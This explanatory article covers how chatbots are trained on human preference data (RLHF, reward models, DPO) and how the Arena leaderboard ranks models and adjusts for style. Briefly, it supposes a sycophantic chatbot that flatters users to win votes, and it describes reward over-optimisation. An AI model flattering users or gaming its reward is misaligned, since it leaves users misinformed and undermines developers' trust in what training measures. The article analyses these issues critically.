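# The value of human preference data in training chatbots, and whether arena rankings understate it

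## What is human preference data, and how does a chatbot learn from it?

Human preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt people prefer. A prompt is whatever a user types to a chatbot, such as a question or an instruction. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta collect this data, sometimes more than a million judgements for one model, and use it to train their chatbots to give the kinds of answers people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

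Chatbots need such adjustment because developers first train the underlying language models to predict what comes next in a very large amount of writing, mostly from the web. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". An untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

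Developers now usually combine several methods in that further training. They train the model on sample conversations to imitate, on preferences, and on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert says the preference stage mostly improves style and qualities that are hard to quantify, with smaller gains in capability.

If he is right, the usual tests will miss much of what the data does. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring answers, such as mathematics or coding tests, and they do not score tone. Some developers and researchers go further and say that preference data makes people like a chatbot more and return to it more often, in ways that benchmark scores do not show. The best-known public measure of what people like is the arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Critics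 say that voters reward the wrong things and that developers can game the votes. The question is whether arena rankings understate or overstate the value of preference data.

### One comparison, from prompt to changed chatbot

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, to "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." He showed the replies side by side in a lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. One poem, in neat rhyming couplets, is about a fish who finds the world vast in a small bowl. The other is looser, with a joke about a three-second memory and some hope of a toy castle. No answer key can settle which is better. If a person reads both and picks the rhyming one, the record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

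One record teaches very little, and no company can ask a person about every answer that its chatbot might write. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number instead of text. The number should be higher for answers that people would choose. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices. If two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person chooses the first is

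$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the rhyming poem 1.2 and the looser one 0.2. The difference is 1, for which the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should choose the rhyming poem. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.2 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. The rewards therefore show which poem people would probably choose, not whether either poem is good.

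Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that people made. For each record it reduces a penalty, or loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the rhyming poem and 1.31 if they chose the other, in which case the adjustment moves the two rewards closer together. People disagree, so the data will contain both choices. If 73 in 100 readers choose the rhyming poem, the average loss is lowest when the rewards differ by almost exactly 1, and that difference would be larger if fewer readers disagreed with the majority.

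How closely a chatbot trained this way follows people's preferences depends on how much those people agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the model whose training method OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with small changes. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted, with 72.4% accuracy, the choices of annotators whose data they had been trained on, and with 69.6% accuracy, the choices of other annotators. A reward model of this kind therefore predicts an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would.

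The chatbot itself changes only in the next step. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person takes part at this point. Written out, the algorithm looks for the chatbot $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

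where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the chatbot's answer. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drift: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it learned from, and without a penalty the chatbot may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. Researchers speak of over-optimisation when training pushes an imperfect measure up while real quality falls.

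A small $\beta$ can turn a mild majority preference into a near-certain choice. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either goldfish poem, and ignore all other poems. With $\beta = 1$, the trained chatbot writes the rhyming one 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of readers who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in its favour rise to about 22,000 to 1, so the chatbot almost never writes the poem that the other 27% of readers prefer.

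Direct preference optimisation reaches the same goal by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around, so that the chatbot's own probabilities express the reward: it equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels when one subtracts them. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

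with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer. Developers can train on stored pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no new answers to generate. It is cheaper and simpler, and from late 2023 many developers of open models adopted it.

### Who judges, and in what form

Most of the human judgements used to train the leading chatbots come from paid annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons from a single prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent and much broader collection, released for the chip maker Nvidia, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and work experience to judge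 code. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

Three to five people judged every pair in that collection. The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and threw out pairs on which even those three differed widely. This is a sensible way to clean a training set, but it means that the very high agreement in the published data reflects the filter as much as the annotators.

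Ordinary users supply judgements too. ChatGPT has at times shown a user two answers and asked which is better. Lambert's *Preference Data* reproduces one such screen, where the two answers are so similar that the choice can carry little information. According to Lambert, some products train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models. Arena votes have the same form, but arena visitors come to the site to compare answers.

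Developers also collect user signals, which people leave without comparing answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the social chatbots it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logged whether a user wrote again within ten minutes, reacted with a heart or a thumb, or left written feedback, and trained small models to predict each of these. The signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so annotators' pairwise choices remained the main reward. The team used only two signals, continuing to chat and the thumbs-up, to help select training examples. Such data is hard to use because a thumbs-up concerns one answer without an alternative, and a user who stops writing may be bored or may have got what she came for.

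The form of the question affects what a developer can learn. A rating scores a single answer, say from 1 to 5, but people use the scale differently, so one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3. Rankings avoid this problem because people only put answers in order, and developers commonly train on them. Many rankings also record how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, with one answer far better at one end, the other far better at the other end, and no option for a tie. Other scales have five points, with a tie in the middle. Training usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

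Meta's developers tried to record how strongly annotators preferred one answer over another. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators marked each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure, and that the training loss required a wider gap in reward for the clearer wins. Lambert notes that Meta dropped this requirement in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the training grew. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness identified the chosen answer in 80.7% of pairs marked significantly better, but in only 54.7% of those marked negligibly better or unsure, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

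### Why compare, and why keep comparing

Developers also train chatbots to imitate ideal answers written by experts, but judging answers is easier than writing them. Someone who could never write a decent poem can still say which of two she prefers. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that expert demonstrations are often harder to collect than relative judgements. Meta found another reason to use comparisons. Its developers checked 180 examples by hand and found that a model trained only by imitation often wrote answers as good as the annotators' own, so they moved their effort from writing answers to comparing them. A model that writes as well as its annotators has little left to learn by imitating them, but it can still learn from which of its answers they prefer.

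In a comparison, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. Training can still benefit if one answer is less wrong and the annotator can tell which. Annotators can't always tell, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a false answer for sounding confident.

The answers being compared should usually come from the model in training. As the chatbot improves, its answers change, and a reward model that has not been trained on the new kind of answer quickly loses accuracy. For Llama 2, Meta gathered more than a million judgements in weekly batches, collecting new ones on the latest version before each round of tuning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already describes collecting fresh samples and retraining the reward model during training. A developer also cannot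 simply use someone else's reward model. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of such models, high accuracy on a general test is necessary for good RLHF but does not guarantee it, and copying the recipe of a strong reward model within one's own training is safer than copying the model.

The rule has exceptions. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models either on their own answers or on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere, then measured how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Training on its own answers raised Llama-3's win rate by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the fixed set. Zephyr, which started out much weaker, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed set. After one round of training on the fixed set, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own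 answers and 3.0 from the fixed set. A weak model seems to need more varied answers before it can benefit fully from comparisons among its own. Because another model supplied the preference labels, the experiment is evidence about which answers to compare but not about who should judge them.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who praise preference data tend to treat three different claims as one: that training on it makes people prefer a chatbot, that it makes them return to the chatbot, and that it makes the chatbot better for them.

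The claim about preference is the easiest to test. Researchers show people answers from the chatbot with and without the training, hide which is which, and count the choices. But the result depends on whose preferences are counted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were not the users who had written the prompts, and may have misread what those users wanted. Pooling more people's choices does not produce a neutral measure of human taste, because the pooled score reflects how the developer sampled the judges and combined their choices, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. The instructions given to annotators also affect what preference data measures. OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta's annotators ranked answers by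 how engaging they were.

Retention is the share of users who are still using a product a given number of days after they first used it. Comparing the retention of two rival chatbots proves little, since one may have attracted keener users. An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning users at random to two or more versions of a product and comparing what they do. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to a new model and 10% to the current one for a week. They measured how regularly people engaged and, among those who engaged at all, how much. Both measures are closely related to retention, but a week is too short to show who will still be using the product in three months.

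Showing that a chatbot is better for its users requires an outcome outside the conversation, such as a correct tax return, a sound decision, or a person's state of mind some weeks later. Benchmarks cover whether answers are right, but neither votes nor return visits can stand in for the rest. A confident falsehood can win a comparison and cost the reader money. A good answer can settle a problem so completely that the user has no reason to come back that week. A sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, might get more votes and more return visits while leaving its users worse off.

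An arena vote bears only on the claim about preference. It records which chatbot one visitor chose on one occasion, and the site cannot measure whether that visitor would have used the chatbot again the next day.

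## How does a crowdsourced arena turn votes into a ranking?

An arena gives each chatbot a score, chosen so that the gap between any two scores matches how often visitors prefer one chatbot to the other. Arena, the best-known site of this kind, opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, then Arena. On 22 November 2026, its main ranking, for everyday text chat, listed 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026).

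### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. She can vote for one answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until she has a favourite. After she votes, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this design and the first 240,000 votes, which came from about 90,000 people. Most conversations were short, with an average of 1.3 turns.

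Hiding the models' names keeps people from voting for a brand. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not affect the rankings. Some visitors try to get round this by asking a chatbot who made it. Arena filters out such conversations, which made up less than 4% of votes in July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also lists a filter that removes about 10% of votes by limiting repeats of very common prompts, and another for users who seem to vote arbitrarily.

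Until recently, every vote in the text ranking came from someone who had asked for a comparison. In March 2026 Arena began turning one in ten direct chats, where a visitor talks to a single model, into a battle between two randomly chosen models. These votes have counted towards the ranking since May. The prompts tend to be longer and harder, and they arrive in the middle of a conversation, which brings the votes a little closer to ordinary use. The new votes also introduced two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

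Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), publicly available models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading models more often. A public model joins the ranking after at least 1,000 votes. Developers may also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. If such a model is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes.

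### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that links rewards to choices when developers train a reward model. Here each chatbot has a single score $s$ for all its answers, and a program looks for the scores that minimise

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{P_t}\Big(-\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}}\big)\Big)$$

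The sum runs over all votes, and $P_t$ is the chance that the site would show the pair being voted on. If one pair appears twice as often as another, each vote on it counts half as much. The formula covers only wins and losses, but Chiang and colleagues note that the approach extends to ties.

The arena's early data can be used to check whether one score per model is enough. GPT-4 Turbo beat an older version of GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, or odds of about 2.1 to 1. The older version beat Mistral 7B, a small open model, in 80% of theirs, or 4 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B at 8.5 to 1, or 89% of the time. It actually won 90%. Other pairs fit less well. Mistral Medium won 87% of its 52 battles with Mistral 7B, while the same calculation through Llama 2 7B predicts 62%. With so few votes, chance may explain much of the difference.

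Arena then multiplies the fitted scores by about 174 and adds a constant, which puts them on the scale that chess players use:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance, and an 18-point lead about 52.6%. As with rewards, only differences count, so a score of 1,500 has no meaning on its own.

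LMArena's open-source ranking program, *Arena-Rank*, computes each score with a 95% confidence interval. The interval accounts for random variation from having a limited number of votes, but not for the possibility that people who visit an arena want different things from people who don't.

### What a few points are worth

In *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 published the text ranking for the week ending 22 November 2026, with intervals and vote counts. The table below lists seven of the top ten models, and its last column applies the formula to their scores.

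| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1,513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |
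| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |

The first-place model should win about 54 votes in 100 against the tenth-place model and 51 in 100 against the runner-up. Using only votes between the top two, the site would need about 9,500 before a 95% interval around 51% excluded an even split. The field was tighter in early September, when IT之家 listed the leader at 1,507 and the rest of the top ten at 1,492 or above. A 15-point gap gives the leader about 52% of votes against the tenth-place model.

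Arena publishes a "rank spread" to show how uncertain each model's position is. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Gemini 4 Neon, in third place, has an interval of 1,504 to 1,522. No other interval lies entirely above that, so its best possible rank is first. All nine other models in the top ten have intervals that reach above 1,504, so its worst possible rank is tenth or lower.

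Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a generous rule. Gemini 4 Carbon could be as low as third and Claude Fable 5.2 as high as third, so they tie, even though the bottom of Carbon's interval (1,517) is above the top of Fable 5.2's (1,512). The votes give some reason to think that visitors prefer Carbon to Fable 5.2, but very little reason to put Carbon ahead of Argon.

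A model's rank can also change even if the model and people's opinion of it stay the same. Muse Wonder was third with 1,511 points in the list that IT之家 published on 16 November. A week later it still had 1,511 points but was fourth, because Gemini 4 Neon had entered above it.

Large gaps are more informative. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, had 1,305 points on Arena's November page, and the leader should beat it in 78% of votes. But even a precise win rate doesn't measure how strongly people feel. A 54% win rate could mean that 54 visitors in 100 much prefer one chatbot and 46 much prefer the other. It could also mean that all 100 see almost no difference and choose nearly at random. Those are very different situations for a company deciding what its users want.

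### Separate rankings for separate tasks

Arena also keeps separate rankings for web development, search, documents, images, video and other categories. Its ranking of AI agents uses signals of how their work went as well as votes. Within text chat, Arena also ranks models on narrower sets of prompts, such as the 5.5% it classes as expert-level or those from fields like law and medicine.

A model's place can change a great deal from one ranking to another. In November 2026 OpenAI had no model in the top 15 for text but four in the top ten for web development, where visitors compare working web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the text ranking in February, had the same text score as Claude Fable 5.2, which joined in November, but for web development Fable 5.2 came first and Opus 4.6 was outside the top ten. The gaps were also wider for web development. The first model led the tenth by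 81 points, which means it would be expected to win about 61% of votes between them. So two models that nearly tie in everyday chat may still differ in capability and in how useful people would find them for other tasks.

Narrower rankings have fewer votes, and positions become very uncertain when votes are few. In December 2025, one version of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked 176 models from only 51,497 votes. The top model had 377 votes, an interval of ±33 points and a rank spread from first to 23rd.

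### Taking length and formatting out of the score

In 2024 many people who followed the ranking thought that some models stood too high. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many found better in use. One suspicion was that voters were rewarding long answers with headings, bold type and bulleted lists. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested this in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) by adding style to the regression that produces the scores. With length as the only feature, the equation is

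$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma z$$

The left side is the log-odds that A wins. The score difference $s_A - s_B$ is on the scale used before Arena converts scores to points. In the new term, $z$ measures how much longer A's answer is, and $\gamma$ is a weight that the program estimates from the votes at the same time as all the scores. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, $\gamma$ is positive, and a model's score no longer includes credit for votes that the length of its answers can explain.

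LMSYS divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, then normalised the result. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for more between short answers than between long ones. Before normalising, the measure is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens and 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS treated the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists in the same way.

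Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. For two models with equal scores, one unit of extra length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. That equals a lead of about 43 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in the text ranking of November 2026. The weight reflects the voters and models of 2024 and may well have changed since.

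When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with it for first on a set of harder prompts.

LMSYS's figures are less clear-cut than its conclusion that length was the dominant factor and formatting secondary. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. The weights for formatting were also much larger when length was not in the regression (0.111 for lists, for example), presumably because long answers tend to have more lists and headings. When two features usually occur together, it is hard to tell from a regression which of them influenced the votes.

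Style control can also remove credit that a model deserved. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. For this reason, the group called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

Arena now applies style control to its text ranking by default. It made an exception for search in August 2025, after finding that style affected votes there differently. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method in April 2025 to emojis and to the positive or negative tone of an answer. The regression also has a separate term for each of the two biases in votes from direct chats, to account for the advantage of being on the left or of coming from the same company.

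The win rates in the table above therefore apply to answers of similar length and formatting. A terse model will win fewer actual votes than its score suggests, and a wordy model will win more. This matters for judging preference data because Lambert holds that training on it mostly improves style. If the training made answers longer for no good reason, style control rightly removes the gain. If it made them easier to read through better layout, the adjusted score may leave out some of the benefit to readers.

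### A ranking with customers

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in April 2025, and announced 100 million dollars in seed funding a month later. In September 2025 it introduced its first paid product, AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's visitors. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that by June 2026 the product was bringing in revenue at a rate of 100 million dollars a year, more than three times the rate in December. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue is not guaranteed to recur.

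Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. These figures cover the whole platform, including images and video, while the text ranking is based on 9.2 million votes.

Reuters reported that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, when it raised $150 million. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

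Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, and those companies have a lot at stake. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes the ranking as influencing funding, product launches and publicity. A developer unhappy with its rank could take its business elsewhere, which gives Arena a reason to keep large customers happy.

Arena answers that its neutrality is "structural" because visitors decide who wins and its rules apply to every developer. Arena says it cannot stop the process once a public model has entered testing, and that it will publish the score. It has released the ranking program and part of the data so that outsiders can check the calculation. *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Arena also argued that the industry needs a neutral third party to measure how models perform with real users.

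These safeguards make it hard to sell a better score outright. They do less about the decisions Arena makes before the calculation starts, such as which models to show more often, which votes to filter out and how much conversation data to share with a developer testing an unreleased model. Outsiders can rerun the program on the votes Arena publishes, but they cannot reproduce the full ranking without the unpublished votes.

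## What does preference training add that benchmark scores miss?

In 2022, OpenAI's annotators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT shared GPT-3's design, but OpenAI had trained it further, first on answers that annotators wrote and then on their comparisons of different answers. The same kind of training lowered scores on several standard tests. Together, these results suggest that those tests don't capture everything people want from a chatbot.

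The well-known contest between the small model and the large one does not show what the comparisons contributed, because the small model had also learned from written answers. Ouyang and colleagues also ran a fairer test between two 175-billion-parameter models. One was trained only on written answers, while the other, InstructGPT, started from that kind of model and then went through RLHF. Annotators preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. On the arena's scale, that would be a lead of about 176 points, while 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026. The preference stage is the main difference between the two models, but the test does not show whether OpenAI could have gained as much by paying for more written answers instead.

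The full-size InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Part of the larger figure therefore reflects GPT-3 not doing what users asked. One prompt was for a short story, in French, about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story, a difference that goes beyond style.

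Annotators who had not supplied training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Why the test scores fell

RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text, and on translation from French to English. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. OpenAI reduced it by adding a third term, after the average reward and the penalty for drift, to the goal of training:

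$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, so training now also favors continuing to predict such text well, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. With this change InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered much of the loss elsewhere, though it stayed behind on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Annotators liked it about as much as before. Raising $\beta$, the penalty on drift, instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores. Much of the loss in benchmark scores therefore came from the training recipe, and recovering it did not require giving up the answers people preferred.

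The tests also covered little of what customers did with the model. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. To see whether training on benchmark-like tasks would produce the answers people wanted, Ouyang and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large public collections of such tasks, using about a million examples from each. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

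Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* goes further, calling benchmarks a poor measure of real-world value and saying that 36% of HellaSwag contains errors. Surge sells human judgements to AI developers, so it has an obvious interest in the argument. Errors in a test also can't by themselves explain a fall in scores, since both models answered the same faulty questions.

Alibaba's Qwen team encountered the same alignment tax a year later. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) compares two versions of a 14-billion-parameter chatbot, one trained on sample conversations and the other also given RLHF. Three annotators ranked the answers to 300 Chinese instructions, and the RLHF version did clearly better. The team adopted OpenAI's fix but warned that too large a $\gamma$ stops the chatbot from learning what people prefer. It found the penalty for drift strong enough to protect scores on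 common sense and reading comprehension, but did not say the same of code or mathematics. The report's benchmark results list only one chatbot of each size, so they do not show how much RLHF lowered scores.

Qwen made the bluntest statement of the trade-off, writing that direct preference optimisation had improved Qwen1.5's results with human judges but degraded its benchmark results. Lambert quotes the sentence as a note on the 2023 models, though Qwen1.5 belongs to the next generation. The team gave no figures, promised a fix, and later deleted the passage.

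### When scores rise as well

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF tended to raise benchmark scores for large models and lower them for small ones, on tests of knowledge, trivia, common sense and story completion. The question format explains some of this, because listing the possible answers in the prompt helped large models and hurt small ones. Of the tests on which OpenAI saw scores fall, Anthropic used only HellaSwag, so the two companies' results conflict less than they seem to.

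*Olmo 3* (2025), a more recent and more detailed paper from the Allen Institute for AI, reports scores for each stage of training. The table gives those scores for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The model learned first from examples, then from preference pairs, and then by reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that a program can check.

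| Stage | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Precise instructions (IFBench) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Preference pairs | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

Preference training raised the scores for mathematics, coding and chat, and lowered only the score for following precise instructions. Longer reinforcement learning later added 5.6 points in mathematics and 20.5 in following instructions, but the chat score fell five points, to exactly where it had been before preference training. That fall is unlikely to be noise, because repeated runs of the chat test vary by about 1.2 points. The institute still released the longer-trained model, which Lambert describes as preferring mathematics, coding and reasoning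 over the versions with the best chat scores. The chat test, AlpacaEval, only approximates people's opinions because it uses a language model as its judge, but people in the later HUMAINE study also tended to like reasoning models less.

The developers chose differently for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning first. Preference pairs often favour the longer answer, and a model trained on them becomes wordy, so the developers dropped chat pairs whose two answers differed by more than 100 tokens. The model then wrote shorter answers and did worse in mathematics, but almost everyone who tried it in-house preferred it, and the team put usability first. After reinforcement learning, the model with shorter answers also performed better. The developers suspect that its shorter answers made better use of the limited length that training allowed. The in-house trials were informal,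 with no counts of who preferred what. Even so, the developers accepted lower scores for answers that people liked, a choice that Lambert's summary of Olmo 3 leaves out.

One Olmo 3 experiment separates the effects of learning by imitation and learning from comparisons unusually well. When a smaller version of the model imitated a set of good answers, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When it learned to prefer those same answers to much weaker ones, the average rose to 72.9. The developers suspect that the good answers were weaker than the examples the model had already trained on, so imitating them no longer helped, but the contrast with bad answers still did. However, no person chose between the answers; the developers labelled a large model's answers "chosen" and a tiny model's "rejected". The experiment is strong evidence for training on comparisons, but it doesn't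 test whether people need to make them.

### Models that people liked for their manner

Lambert cites Starling Beta, a small chatbot released in March 2024, as an example of preference training done well. Its developers further trained an existing chatbot, OpenChat, using only a reward model and reinforcement learning. It climbed ten places on the arena. Its answers grew longer, but Lambert thinks the extra length helped the people voting.

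Since the two chatbots share everything up to that last stage, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of preference training, but not of human preference data, because a language model produced the labels. The arena was also not a fully independent test, because the developers had already checked the reward model against arena voters' preferences. According to its model card, *Starling RM 34B*, the reward model picked the winner in 80.7% of a set of published arena battles. Ten places may mean few or many points, depending on how close together the scores were in that part of the ranking.

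Llama 3, which Meta released the following month, also did very well on the arena. Lambert says the accepted reason is that it had a more fun personality and gave more succinct and clever answers than its rivals. If so, a model can win votes by its manner without writing longer answers. But this explanation came after the fact. Llama 3 also differed from its rivals in size, data and every stage of training, and nobody compared it with a version that differed only in personality.

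In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a more capable model. Users protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says these subscribers wanted more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a tone and adjust the warmth.

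The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that developers could still use the model through its programming interface. GPT-5.1, which the protest had helped to shape, left ChatGPT on 11 March.

That 0.1% makes the attachment look rarer than it was. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Fortune (2026) put the number at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Some of them complained that GPT-5.2 had new guardrails against the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that every model can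 say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

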